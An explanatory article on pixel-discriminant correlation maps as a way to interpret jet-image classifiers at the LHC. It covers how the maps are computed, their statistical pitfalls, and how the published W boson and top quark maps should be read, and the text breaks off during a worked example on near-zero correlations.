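# Pixel-discriminant correlation maps: how they explain image classifiers, and what they can and cannot show

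## Jet images, classifier outputs and the origin of correlation maps

A pixel-discriminant correlation map summarises how an image classifier's output varies with the brightness of each pixel. To make one, an analyst runs the classifier on a large sample of images and computes the Pearson correlation between each pixel's intensity and the classifier's output. The map has the same shape as the images and usually shows positive correlations in red and negative ones in blue. Particle physicists introduced the method in 2015 to inspect neural networks that sort sprays of particles by their origin. The calculation uses no physics, so it works for any image classifier as long as the images are aligned so that each pixel position corresponds to the same thing in all of them.

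### Jets and jet images

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, collides protons, and the collisions produce energetic quarks and gluons. Detectors never record a quark or gluon alone. Quarks and gluons carry a property called colour charge, and when they move apart, new quarks appear from the vacuum and quickly combine into a spray of stable particles, according to ATLAS Open Data, the public-data site of one of the LHC experiments. The original quark or gluon also emits gluons as it travels outward, and these can split into more gluons. The result is a jet, which Symmetry's *Jets*, a short explainer for the public, describes as a relatively narrow cascade that ends in particles such as protons, pions and kaons.

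The particles of a jet deposit their energy in the calorimeter, a part of the detector whose cells form a grid around the collision point. In *Jet-Images*, Cogan, Kagan and colleagues (2014) treated a square of 25 by 25 cells around each simulated jet as a greyscale picture. Each cell is a pixel whose intensity is the cell's transverse energy, the part of the energy directed across the beam. Unlike a typical photograph, a jet image is mostly empty. In a follow-up with the same main title, de Oliveira, Kagan and colleagues (2015) reported that roughly 5 to 10 per cent of pixels contain any energy.

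Most jets come from ordinary quarks and gluons. A few come from heavier particles, such as a W boson (a carrier of the weak force, with a mass of about 80 GeV) or a top quark (about 173 GeV). Almost as soon as they are produced, these particles decay, a W boson often into two quarks and a top quark into three. If the parent was moving fast enough, the resulting sprays overlap and the reconstruction software groups them into a single jet. For W bosons with a transverse momentum of 250 to 300 GeV, the two quarks are about 0.6 apart in the detector's angular units, or six pixels, so the jet's energy tends to form two separate concentrations, called subjets. The leading subjet carries the most transverse momentum and the subleading subjet the next most.

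Physicists want to pick out these jets because many proposed extensions of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, contain new heavy particles that would decay into W bosons or top quarks, so a W jet can be a sign of an unknown particle. But proton collisions produce far more ordinary quark and gluon jets. Physicists call the W or top jets the signal, the ordinary jets the background, and a program that separates them a tagger.

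Image-based taggers and correlation maps both need aligned images. In Cogan and colleagues' comparison with face recognition, finding the two subjets is like finding the eyes, and shifting and rotating the image puts the eyes in the same pixels every time. The average of many W jets shows two clear subjets after this step, but no sign of them without it. Jets can also be represented as sequences, trees, sets or graphs of particles, as Kagan's (2020) review *Image-Based Jet Analysis* mentions, but these have no fixed positions at which to compute a correlation across jets.

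### Classifier output, covariance and correlation

A tagger takes a jet image *x* and returns a single number *c*(*x*), the classifier output, which physicists call the discriminant. For a neural network, it is usually the probability that the jet is signal, between 0 and 1; for simpler methods, it may be a score with no fixed range. To select jets, physicists choose a threshold and keep the jets that score above it. A higher threshold removes more background but also loses more signal. A correlation map uses the value of *c*(*x*) before any threshold is applied.

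The correlation is easiest to understand with an example from outside physics. Suppose someone counts open umbrellas and cars with their wipers on at a street corner every morning for a year. Both counts are above their yearly averages on wet mornings and below them on dry ones, so multiplying the two deviations from average gives a positive number in either case. The covariance is the average of these products over the year. A positive covariance means that the two counts rise and fall together, and a negative one means that the first tends to be high when the second is low.

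Covariance is larger on a busier street even if the pattern is the same. Pearson's correlation coefficient corrects for this by dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of both counts, which measure how far each count typically is from its average. The coefficient lies between −1 and 1. At either extreme the points fall exactly on a straight line, while at 0 there is no straight-line trend, though there may still be a curved relation. In a correlation map, each image corresponds to a morning, the intensity of one pixel to the umbrellas, and the classifier output to the wipers.

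### From the Fisher-jet to the correlation map

Physicists had a picture of a jet classifier before they had correlation maps. In August 2013 Cogan, Kagan and colleagues (2013), in *Applying Computer Vision to Jet Flavor Identification*, a workshop talk, proposed using linear methods on the whole image, partly because the "transparency" of these methods would let physicists inspect them. Their choice was Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard tool in face recognition. It finds the combination of pixels that pushes the two classes as far apart as possible relative to the scatter within each class. With two classes there is an explicit solution:

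F = (C_W + C_L)⁻¹ (μ_W − μ_L)

Here μ_W and μ_L are the average images of W jets and of ordinary ("light") jets, and C_W and C_L are tables of covariances between pixels within each class. The solution F holds one weight per pixel. To classify a jet, the program multiplies each pixel's value by its weight and adds up the products.

F has one weight per pixel, so it can be drawn as an image, called the Fisher-jet in the 2014 paper. Energy in a pixel with a positive weight is evidence for a W jet, energy in one with a negative weight is evidence for an ordinary jet, and the weight's magnitude gives the strength of that evidence. The weights near the leading subjet were close to zero because both kinds of jet have one, whereas a hard second subjet was strong evidence for a W jet. The method also classified well. With the threshold set to let through one ordinary jet in ten, the 2013 version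 kept 40 per cent of W jets in the momentum window starting at 250 GeV, against 32 per cent for N-subjettiness, a hand-designed measure of how two-pronged a jet is. Cogan and colleagues nevertheless attributed much of the technique's power to the fact that a physicist could look at it, and remarked that the available non-linear methods give less physical intuition.

Two years later, de Oliveira and colleagues applied such methods, training deep neural networks on 8 million simulated jets. The networks separated W jets from background much better than the Fisher discriminant did. One of them passed the image through three rounds of filtering, with 32 filters in each, and then through a layer of 64 units before it produced an output. A pixel's contribution to that output depends on the values of the other pixels, so no fixed list of weights, like the Fisher-jet, can describe the network.

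The team instead drew pictures of the network's parts, such as the first-layer filters and the average of the 500 images that most strongly activated a given unit. To picture the whole network, they computed the correlation of its output with each pixel and named the result the "deep correlation jet-image". They wrote that this image offers a guide to the information inside the network, but not "a direct view" of it. They also called such pictures an approximation to the network and expected them to help physicists invent new variables, much as the Fisher-jet had.

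A correlation map has the same format as the Fisher-jet and a similar colour scheme, but the two can conflict at the same pixel, even for a linear classifier. A Fisher weight is exactly the amount by which the classifier's output changes when one pixel increases by one unit and the others stay fixed. A correlation coefficient measures how the pixel and the output varied together over the sample.

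*Deep-learning Top Taggers or The End of QCD?* (Kasieczka, Plehn and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to top quarks with a correlation map for the DeepTop network. The name "pixel-discriminant correlation maps" comes from a 2020 review by Kagan, a co-author of both *Jet-Images* papers, who listed the maps among the tools for interpreting jet taggers.

Kagan also gave two reasons for wanting such tools. Physicists need to check that a tagger uses reasonable physical information and not some spurious feature of the data. They also need to know that a tagger trained on simulated jets does not rely heavily on features that the simulation gets wrong. This matters because taggers usually learn from simulation, where the origin of every jet is known, and then have to work on real collisions. For ImageTop, a top tagger of the CMS experiment at the LHC, the review reports that efficiency differed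 between real and simulated data by around 10 per cent at low momentum, and the rate of false alarms by up to 20 per cent in one type of event.

### One image or a whole sample

Outside physics, the best-known pictures of what an image classifier does are saliency maps, and a correlation map is easily mistaken for one. A saliency map is a set of scores for one image and one prediction. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* divides the methods for making these maps into two families. Some hide or alter parts of the image and record how the prediction changes. Others compute the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as a pixel gets slightly brighter.

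In one of the chapter's examples, a network gave the label "greyhound", with a probability of 35 per cent, to a photograph of a dog guarding a book. Two gradient methods highlighted the dog but also some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM, a method that works from one of the network's later layers, highlighted only the book. Nobody could tell which was right, because there is no known correct answer to compare them with.

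A correlation map is computed from many jets, so it cannot tell an analyst why the tagger accepted a particular one. It gives an overview of thousands of jets at once, with little computation and no access to the inside of the network. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, distinguish "local" methods, whose scores depend on the input, from "global" ones, whose scores are a property of the model only. Correlation maps fit neither description well. They do not depend on any single input, but they do depend on the sample, so the same tagger can have different maps for different collections of jets.

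### Association and reliance

A correlation map measures association, meaning whether a pixel and the classifier output vary together over the sample, for whatever reason. It does not measure reliance, meaning whether the output would change if someone changed that pixel and left the other pixels as they are. A pixel can be associated with the output even if the classifier does not rely on it, just as umbrellas and windscreen wipers are strongly associated because people use both in the rain, although folding an umbrella does not stop any wipers.

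The same can happen in an image. Haufe and colleagues describe a case in which a watermark appeared more often on pictures of one class, so a classifier could use it as a shortcut. A classifier that ignores the watermark and recognises the object will still give high outputs for pictures of that class. Because those pictures carry the watermark more often, the watermark's pixels will correlate with the output. A correlation map would therefore highlight the watermark whether or not the classifier used it.

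In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) produced the effect with real data. They trained a linear model on US health survey records to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index, which was also in the records. They then divided the credit for the predictions among the variables using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Body mass index received no credit under a version of the rule that breaks the links between variables, but it received some under a version that preserves them, because it correlates with the inputs the model used.

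A model can also rely on an input that is uncorrelated with its output. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure and not to age, but normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model subtracts the normal value for the patient's age from the measured pressure. If the difference is unrelated to age, the correlation between age and the model's output is zero. Yet changing the age entry while keeping the blood pressure fixed changes the prediction. Age here is a suppressor, an input that helps only by removing irrelevant variation from another input.

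Measuring reliance requires intervening on the inputs. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) scramble one variable so that it no longer carries information about the outcome, then divide the model's expected error after the scrambling by its expected error before. A ratio of 2 means the error doubled, and a ratio of 1 means no reliance. Their measure concerns accuracy, whereas the definition above concerns the output, but the logic is the same. Computing a correlation map involves no intervention, because every image enters the classifier unaltered.

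Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between explaining the model and explaining associations in the data depends on the purpose. In their tests on loan data, applicants who wanted to lower their predicted risk of default did far better with attributions that track the model, because changing a variable the model ignores does not change its prediction. When the aim was to find which 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, attributions that spread credit among correlated genes found more of the 40. A physicist who hopes to discover how W jets differ from ordinary jets has an aim closer to the gene search, and a correlation map may serve it well.

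Kagan's two reasons both require the physicist to know what a tagger relies on, since they concern whether it uses spurious information and whether it depends on badly simulated pixels. The literature on jet taggers has not always distinguished reliance from correlation, which is what the maps measure. Kasieczka and colleagues introduced their correlation map to show which pixels "have an impact" on the label, and Kagan concluded from the same map that the network "relies heavily" on identifying the third subjet of a top quark decay. That may well be true, since top quarks decay into three quarks, but a network that recognised top jets by another feature that usually accompanies a third subjet would have much the same map.

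## How a correlation map is computed

The calculation for a correlation map is short and always the same, but choices such as which jets to include and how to align them can change the map a great deal.

### From a sample to a picture

The sample should contain both signal and background, preferably in images the classifier did not see in training, since a network can be more confident about images it has partly memorised. Kasieczka and colleagues simulated 600,000 images of each class, trained their top tagger DeepTop on 150,000 of each, and computed its map from 10,000 of each. The analyst aligns every image in the same way and runs the classifier on it to get one output per image.

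For each pixel there are now two lists of numbers, the pixel's intensities and the classifier's outputs, with one entry per image. Their correlation is the sum of the products of paired deviations from average, divided by the overall size of the deviations in both lists. Kasieczka and colleagues write it as

r_ij = Σ (x_ij − x̄_ij)(y − ȳ) / [ √Σ (x_ij − x̄_ij)² · √Σ (y − ȳ)² ]

Here x_ij is the intensity of the pixel in row i and column j, y is the classifier output *c*(*x*), a bar marks an average over the sample, and every sum runs over the images. The numerator is N times the covariance, where N is the number of images. Each square root is √N times a standard deviation, so the factors of N cancel.

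The analyst computes one correlation coefficient per pixel, which makes 1,600 for images of 40 by 40 pixels, then places each one at its pixel's position and colours it red or blue by its sign. The colour scale should be symmetric about zero, because otherwise a pixel with no correlation is tinted. Two maps can be compared by eye only if their colour scales have the same limits.

The 2017 review *Jet Substructure at the Large Hadron Collider* defines the map in the same way and cautions that it captures only linear information about the output. *Identifying the Quantum Properties of Hadronic Resonances using Machine Learning* (2021) shows maps for both the true labels and the network's, and adds that the coefficients miss any correlation that depends on several pixels at once.

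The formula printed in the preprint of Kagan's review does not give a correlation. It divides by σ_x and σ_c, which should be standard deviations, but the text defines them as variances. It also omits the factor 1/N before the sum. These must be notation errors, since the review calls the result a Pearson coefficient, but anyone who copies the formula into code will get values outside the range −1 to 1.

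### Four images worked by hand

Suppose a classifier gives four images the outputs 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The outputs average 0.5, so their deviations are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and the squared deviations add up to 0.2. The table shows four pixels of these images.

| Pixel | Intensity in the four images | Sum of products | Sum of squared pixel deviations | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.95 |
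| B | 2, 2, 1, 1 | −0.4 | 1 | −0.89 |
| C | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Pixel A averages 1, so its deviations are −1, 0, 0 and 1. Multiplying them by the output deviations gives 0.3, 0, 0 and 0.3, which add up to 0.6. The denominator is √2 × √0.2, or about 0.63, so the coefficient is 0.95. Pixel B is brighter in the two images with low outputs, so its coefficient is negative.

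Pixel C is bright in the images with the lowest and the highest output, and the two contributions cancel, giving a correlation of zero. This rules out a straight-line trend but not other relationships. Pixel D never varies, so the formula divides zero by zero. Many programs then return "not a number", and if the analyst replaces this with zero, D will look just like C on the map. Showing pixels that never vary in a separate colour, such as grey, avoids this.

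Dividing all of A's intensities by 1,000, as in a change of units from GeV to TeV, divides both the numerator and the denominator of the formula by 1,000, so r remains 0.95. The formula printed in Kagan's review omits 1/N and uses variances in place of standard deviations. It gives A a value of 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.05) = 24, which becomes 24,000 after the change of units. Either error alone would also make the result wrong. Omitting only 1/N gives 3.8, and using variances but keeping 1/N gives 6.

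Changing the pixel units does not affect the correlation step, but feeding dimmer images to the classifier may change its outputs and therefore the map. When Kasieczka and colleagues dimmed all pixels by 25 per cent before running DeepTop, its rejection of background fell by about 10 per cent.

### The mix of classes and event weights

The proportion of signal in the sample affects every coefficient. Suppose a pixel has energy in 30 per cent of signal jets and 10 per cent of background jets, always in the same amount, and a perfect classifier returns 1 for signal and 0 for background. In an even mix, the pixel's correlation with the output is 0.25. If only one jet in 100 is signal, the correlation is 0.07, even though the classifier and the jets in each class are the same. An even mix, like DeepTop's, gives strong colours, but in real collisions background dominates. A map is therefore hard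 to interpret unless the reader knows its class proportions.

Simulated jets often carry weights, so that some count more than others. *Kernel Estimation in High-Energy Physics* explains one reason. Physicists simulate each process separately, and the number of events they generate does not match how often the process occurs in nature, so they weight the events to restore the right proportions. Weights can also make two classes more alike. De Oliveira and colleagues weighted their W jets to match the background's distribution of transverse momentum, and used the weights in both training and measuring performance.

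To include weights in a map, the analyst replaces each plain average by a weighted one:

x̄ = Σ w x / Σ w

cov(x, c) = Σ w (x − x̄)(c − c̄) / Σ w

The variances change in the same way, and r is still the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Multiplying all weights by the same number has no effect, but changing their relative sizes changes the map because it then describes a different population of jets. Some analysts therefore choose weights that remove known differences between the classes, such as a difference in mass.

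### Alignment

DeepTop's full preprocessing aligns the images in five steps:

1. Find the three brightest spots with a filter of 3 by 3 pixels.
2. Shift the image so that the brightest spot is at the centre.
3. Rotate it so that the second brightest is at twelve o'clock.
4. Flip it, if necessary, so that the third is in the right half.
5. Crop it to 40 by 40 pixels.

Without the rotation, the second spot could be anywhere around the centre, and in de Oliveira and colleagues' average W jet it is smeared into a ring. The subjets are about six pixels apart, so the ring is about 38 pixels long. Any one pixel on it would contain the middle of the subleading subjet in about one jet in 38, so a correlation that should fill a few pixels would spread over the whole ring. Without the flip, a top quark's third subjet would fall on the left as often as on the right, and the map would lose any difference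 between the two sides.

The orientation of the jets differs between papers. De Oliveira and colleagues rotate the subleading subjet to the bottom of the image, so the same feature appears below the centre in their maps and above it in DeepTop's. When a jet has no subleading subjet, they rotate it until the long axis of its energy distribution is vertical. So even after alignment, the bottom of the image does not show quite the same feature in every jet.

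Alignment also alters the images. A rotated grid of pixels rarely lines up with the original one, so the program interpolates, which spreads energy into neighbouring pixels and makes them vary together. Rotation can also change the mass calculated from the pixels. In a two-particle example from de Oliveira and colleagues, a quarter turn reduces the mass from √2 to about 1. Shifting an image along the beam direction would also distort the mass if the pixels recorded energy, which is one reason both teams use transverse energy instead.

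DeepTop performed slightly better on images that were only centred and cropped than on fully preprocessed ones. But Kasieczka and colleagues considered full preprocessing useful for visualising what the network learns, and gave the correlation map as their example. An analyst could keep the better performance and get an aligned map by running the classifier on the centred images and correlating its output with the pixels of the fully aligned versions. That map would still show association correctly, but its pixels would no longer be the classifier's inputs.

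### Normalised images and empty pixels

Analysts often normalise each image by dividing its pixels by a number chosen so that the squares of the results add up to 1. This differs from a change of units because every image has its own divisor, which depends on all of its pixels.

Suppose pixels A and D from the worked example are the only two pixels in the images, and the outputs stay as they were. In the first image, A is 0 and D is 1, so D remains 1 after normalisation. In the last image, A is 2 and D is 1, so the divisor is √5 and D becomes 0.45. Over the four images, D now takes the values 1, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.45, and its correlation with the output is −0.95. D was constant before normalisation, but it is now one of the strongest pixels on the map, only because A got brighter.

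Normalisation can also change the classifier. De Oliveira and colleagues trained one convolutional network on normalised images and another on the original ones. The network trained on normalised images classified better, even though normalisation blurs the jet's mass. *Deep Learning for the Classification of Quenched Jets* (2021) compared the outputs of several networks for jets that had crossed the hot matter made in collisions of heavy nuclei. The networks with access to the jet's transverse momentum gave closely correlated outputs, while the outputs of a network trained on normalised images correlated less closely with theirs. Maps of two networks, one trained with normalisation and one without, can therefore differ because the pixels differ, because the outputs differ, or both.

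An analyst can train on normalised images and still compute the map from the un-normalised ones. *Deep learning jet modifications in heavy-ion collisions* (2020) computes its map from the un-normalised images, correlating each pixel with a continuous measure of the jet's energy loss instead of a classifier's output. The map's colours therefore show where energy was present, not each pixel's share of the image's energy.

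Most pixels of a jet image are empty most of the time, and this limits how large their coefficients can be. Suppose a pixel has energy in a fraction *p* of the images, always in the same amount, and the average output of those images is *d* standard deviations above the overall average. The correlation is then

r = d √( p / (1 − p) )

When *d* is 1, a pixel with energy in 10 per cent of the images has a correlation of 0.33, and one with energy in 1 per cent has a correlation of 0.10. A pale colour near the edge of a map can therefore belong to a pixel that is rarely active but whose activity goes with a much higher output.

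### Probability or score

Most taggers calculate a score with no fixed range and then convert it to a probability between 0 and 1. In a network with a single output, the conversion is usually a sigmoid function, and the score is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of signal probability to background probability. A map can use either the score or the probability. Adding a constant to the output or multiplying it by a positive constant doesn't change the map, but the sigmoid is nonlinear, so the two maps will generally differ.

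The difference is greatest for a confident classifier. Suppose four images have probabilities of 0.01, 0.5, 0.99 and 0.9999. The last two are almost equal as probabilities but far apart as log-odds, at 4.6 and 9.2. A pixel with energy only in the third image and a pixel with energy only in the fourth have similar correlations with the probability, 0.52 and 0.53, but their correlations with the log-odds are 0.26 and 0.78. A map computed from probabilities therefore mostly shows what separates jets the network accepts from jets it rejects, while one computed from log-odds also shows what separates nearly certain cases from likely ones.

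DeepTop has two outputs, a signal probability and a background probability. They add up to 1, so using the wrong one reverses every colour on the map.

Spearman's rank correlation gives a map that does not depend on this choice. It replaces each value with its rank by size, then applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. Probability and log-odds put the images in the same order, so they give the same map. *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (Yu and Hutson, 2020) notes that rank correlation is also less sensitive to extreme values, which matters because intensities in jet images span many orders of magnitude. If the last value of pixel A were 200 instead of 2, Pearson's coefficient would fall from 0.95 to 0.78, while the rank correlation would stay at 0.95. But ranks discard the amount of energy, and the many images in which a pixel is empty all share one tied rank.

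### Sampling error

Another 20,000 jets from the same simulation would give a slightly different map. If a pixel and the output are unrelated, the coefficient has a standard error of about 1/√N. This is 0.007 for DeepTop's 20,000 images, and it would be 0.0006 for the 3 million jets that de Oliveira and colleagues set aside for testing.

A map contains many coefficients, so some will look large by chance. If no pixel had any real correlation and an analyst tested all 1,600 at the usual 5 per cent level, about 80 would appear significant. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, which raises the threshold from about 2 standard errors to 4.2. This threshold is a correlation of about 0.029 for 20,000 images, but 0.13 for only 1,000. Any colour fainter than the threshold could be noise.

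The standard error of 1/√N assumes that the pixel and the output are independent, which is a stronger condition than having no correlation. Pixel C has no correlation with the output, but the two are clearly related. DiCiccio and Romano (2015), in *Robust Permutation Tests For Correlation And Regression Coefficients*, show that for uncorrelated but dependent quantities, the standard error in large samples is τ/√N, where

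τ² = E[ (x − μ_x)² (c − μ_c)² ] / (σ_x² σ_c²)

Here E is the population average, μ_x and μ_c are the means of the pixel and output, and σ_x and σ_c are their standard deviations. τ can take any value from zero up. It equals 1 if the pixel and output are independent, and exceeds 1 when unusual values of the pixel tend to come with unusual values of the output. Suppose the outputs average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.35, and a rarely active pixel has energy only in images whose outputs are close to 0 or 1. Then τ is about 0.5/0.35, or 1.4, and the threshold should be about 0.04 instead of 0.029.

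A permutation test replaces the theoretical standard error with a simulated one. The analyst shuffles the outputs among the images, which breaks any link between pixel and output, and recomputes the coefficient. Repeating this perhaps a thousand times shows how large a coefficient chance alone can produce. To test a whole map, the analyst uses the same shuffle for every pixel and records the largest coefficient, ignoring its sign. The map's threshold is the value that only 5 per cent of these maxima exceed. Because shuffling the outputs leaves each image intact, this method accounts for the correlations between neighbouring pixels, which the Bonferroni correction ignores.

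But shuffling has the same weakness as the simple formula, because it makes the pixel and the output independent. DiCiccio and Romano prove that the test is exact for the hypothesis of independence but can be badly inaccurate for the hypothesis of zero correlation, however large the sample. When τ is large, the test produces too many false positives. It can also lead an analyst to conclude that a correlation is positive when it is slightly negative, so a pixel that should be pale blue on the map would be red.

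To correct this, they estimate τ from the data and divide the coefficient by it, both for the real data and after every shuffle. The test remains exact when the two quantities are independent, and in large samples it also has the right error rate when they are dependent but uncorrelated, a result that *Randomization Inference* (2024) restates. Yu and Hutson extended the method to rank correlations. In their simulations, the ordinary permutation test gave more false positives as the dependence between two uncorrelated quantities grew stronger, while the corrected test's false-positive rate stayed close to the nominal 5 per cent with as few as 10 observations.

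Weights increase the sampling error, because a few heavy images can dominate the sums. Bahl, Plehn and Revelli (2026), in *Generative Amplification with Surrogate Monte Carlo*, measure the loss for weighted collision events with the Kish effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size equals the number of images when all weights are equal. If 19,900 of 20,000 images have a weight of 1 and the other 100 have a weight of 100, it falls to 877. The standard error then rises from 0.007 to 0.034, and the Bonferroni threshold for 1,600 pixels rises from 0.029 to 0.14.

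Even this correction can be too small. Bahl and colleagues warn that their error estimate based on n_eff breaks down in sparsely populated regions where a few events have large weights. The outer pixels of a jet image are at risk for the same reason, since a single heavily weighted jet with energy there can determine their colour. For weighted maps, *PermCor*, an R package by Fang, Yu and Hutson, provides a weighted version of the corrected permutation test.

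## Reading sign and size: the W boson and top quark taggers

Most habits for reading correlation maps come from two examples, a W boson tagger and a top quark tagger. Both used simulated jets, so physicists already knew how the two classes differ and could check the maps' colours against those differences.

### The W boson map

To produce W jets, de Oliveira and colleagues simulated a hypothetical heavy particle, the W′, that decays into a W boson and a Z boson. They made every W decay into two quarks and every Z into neutrinos, which escape the detector, so the jet with the highest transverse momentum in each signal collision came from the W. Jets of both classes had a transverse momentum of 250 to 300 GeV and a mass of 65 to 95 GeV, a range that includes the W boson's mass of 80 GeV. The team removed small clusters that carried less than 5 per cent of a jet's momentum, then converted each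 jet to an image of 25 by 25 pixels. They used another 2 million images, separate from the training and test sets, to tune the networks' design.

They compared a convolutional network with a MaxOut network. The convolutional network's first layer scanned the image with filters of 11 by 11 pixels, large enough to cover both subjets of a W jet at once. Filters of 3 by 3 pixels, the usual choice for photographs, did worse, perhaps because jet images are so empty. In the MaxOut network, each first-layer unit received all 625 pixels, computed five different weighted sums of them and passed on the largest. This network separated the classes slightly better than the convolutional one.

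The team computed a map for each network from signal and background jets combined, and the two maps share the same main features. The strongest positive correlation is below the centre, where the alignment puts the subleading subjet. The correlation is close to zero at the centre, where the leading subjet is. Lopsided coloured regions surround both subjets, and the team linked them to the extra radiation in background jets. The rest of the jet area is weakly negative. Some of the lopsidedness probably comes from the alignment, since the team flipped every image so that its right half held more energy than its left.

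The positive patch is compact because of how a W boson decays. The smallest angle between its two quarks is about twice the W's mass divided by its transverse momentum, or 0.64 at 250 GeV and 0.53 at 300 GeV, a difference of only about one pixel. Kagan notes that the position of the second subjet is less restricted in ordinary jets.

In a separate test, de Oliveira and colleagues combined each network's output with one hand-designed variable at a time and checked whether the pair separated the classes better than the network alone. Adding N-subjettiness or the distance between the subjets made no difference, which suggests that the networks had already captured that information. Adding the jet's mass did help, so the networks had not fully learned it. The maps do not show this gap, because a jet's mass depends on the energies and positions of all its pixels together and no single pixel's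 colour could reveal it.

### The top quark map

For DeepTop, Kasieczka and colleagues simulated collisions that produce either a pair of top quarks or two ordinary jets. They selected wide jets with a transverse momentum of 350 to 450 GeV, so that one jet could easily contain all three quarks from a top decay. A signal jet also had to lie close to a simulated top quark. They set no mass window. The network had four convolutional layers with eight filters each, followed by three layers of 64 units.

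The map is negative at the centre and positive at twelve o'clock, the position of the second subjet, and in the right half, where the alignment puts the third. The team described the negative region in causal terms: "A large energy deposition in the center leads to classification as background." They found the pattern consistent with the average images of the two classes, and began their next chapter by saying they could "understand its workings and trust its outcome". *Top Quark Physics in the Large Hadron Collider era* (Russell, 2017), a doctoral thesis by one of the paper's authors, repeats the map, the causal reading and the statement of trust.

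### Why the two maps look flipped

Kagan printed the two maps side by side and remarked that their structure is similar, but the signal and background regions appear inverted. A footnote attributes the apparent inversion to the two papers' opposite rotation conventions.

To compare the maps, a reader needs to flip one of them vertically. Rotating it by 180 degrees would also swap left and right, which must stay in place because the right side holds more of the total energy in the W images and the third-brightest spot in the DeepTop images. The scales also differ. A W image covers 2.5 by 2.5 of the detector's angular units and a DeepTop image about 4 by 3.5, so at the same printed size, a given distance represents a larger angle in the DeepTop map.

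| | W boson maps | Top quark map |
|---|---|---|
| Transverse momentum | 250 to 300 GeV | 350 to 450 GeV |
| Mass window | 65 to 95 GeV | none |
| Leading subjet (centre) | near zero | negative |
| Second subjet | strongly positive, below the centre | positive, above the centre |
| Other regions | mostly weakly negative | positive in the right half |

After mirroring, the second subjet is positive in the same place in both maps, but the difference at the centre remains. The mass window probably explains much of this difference. An ordinary jet with nearly all its energy in one core has a low mass. In Kasieczka and colleagues' background sample, the mass peaks at around 20 GeV once an algorithm has removed the soft radiation. A window of 65 to 95 GeV excludes most such jets, so the remaining background jets have their energy spread out, much as W jets do. DeepTop's background includes the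 single-core jets. Because all the jets have similar total momentum, a jet with a very bright centre has little energy left for other pixels and is usually background.

### What the sign means

A positive coefficient reflects low outputs when a pixel is dim as much as high outputs when it is bright. In the red patch of the W map, jets with a bright second subjet tend to get high outputs, and jets with no energy there tend to get low ones.

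Taggers usually give high outputs to signal, so red regions are where signal-like jets have more energy. But which class counts as signal is not always obvious. In *Identifying the Quantum Properties of Hadronic Resonances using Machine Learning*, the networks distinguish between pairs of hypothetical new particles, neither of which is a natural background. One map compares a particle that decays to quarks with one that decays to gluons. The main text links the orange regions to the gluons, but the caption links them to the first-named particle, which decays to quarks. The map alone doesn't show which is right, so a caption needs to state clearly which class a positive value favours.

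The sign describes an association, so the DeepTop map supports the statement that jets with more energy at the centre tend to get lower outputs, but not the team's causal claim. Adding energy to a jet's central pixel alone might lower the output, raise it or leave it unchanged.

### What the size means

The square of the coefficient has an exact meaning. Suppose an analyst predicts the output from one pixel with the best-fitting straight line,

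ĉ = c̄ + r (σ_c / σ_x)(x − x̄)

where *ĉ* is the predicted output. The variance of the prediction errors is (1 − r²) σ_c², so r² is the share of the output's variance that the line accounts for. In the worked example with four images, pixel A had intensities 0, 1, 1 and 2 and the outputs were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The best line predicts 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The squared errors add up to 0.02, against 0.2 for the squared deviations of the outputs from their average, so the line accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. That is the square of A's coefficient, 0.95.

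The share of variance is the square of the correlation coefficient, so a map's colours make weak correlations look more substantial than they are. A coefficient of 0.4 corresponds to 16 per cent of the variance, while a coefficient of 0.2, half as strong on the colour scale, corresponds to only 4 per cent. With 20,000 images, a coefficient of 0.029 passes the Bonferroni threshold for 1,600 pixels but accounts for less than 0.1 per cent of the variance.

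These shares do not have to add up to 100 per cent. Pixel B, with intensities 2, 2, 1 and 1, accounts for 80 per cent, which brings the total with A to 170 per cent. The output in this example is exactly 0.6 + 0.2A − 0.2B, so the two pixels together account for 100 per cent. Their shares overlap because B tends to be dim when A is bright. In other cases the sum is far below 100 per cent, because the output depends on pixels in ways that a straight line does not capture. An analyst therefore cannot add up the squared correlations over the pixels of the second subjet and report the total as the subjet's contribution.

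The size of a coefficient is also unrelated to the pixel's brightness. The correlation divides by each pixel's standard deviation, so a faint pixel can have as strong a colour as a bright one. Suppose the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.35 and two pixels have the same colour on the map because both have a coefficient of 0.3. The pixel near a subjet has a standard deviation of 20 GeV, and the pixel near the edge has a standard deviation of 0.2 GeV. For both, an increase of one standard deviation goes with an output about 0.1 higher. Per GeV, however, the increase in output is 100 times as large for the edge pixel.

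Whether faint energy matters to a tagger has to be tested separately. Kasieczka and colleagues did this by ignoring all pixels below a minimum energy. Removing pixels below 3 GeV made DeepTop only slightly worse at rejecting background, while higher thresholds reduced the rejection roughly in proportion. They applied each threshold in both training and testing, so the result shows that the faintest pixels add little useful information, but not whether the original network, trained with those pixels, responded to them.

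### What a value near zero means

The correlation is near zero at the centre of the W map because, as de Oliveira and colleagues explain, both kinds of jet have an energetic leading subjet. The brightness there therefore varies little with the output. The Fisher-jet's weights are also close to zero at the centre, but unlike a zero correlation, a zero weight guarantees that changing the pixel has no effect on the output.

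For example, suppose a classifier divides the energy of the second subjet by that of the leading one and returns the ratio. Four jets have these energies:

| Leading subjet (GeV) | Second subjet (GeV) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 10 | 0.102 |
| 102 | 10 | 0.098 |
| 98 | 50 | 0.510 |
| 102 | 50 | 0.490 |

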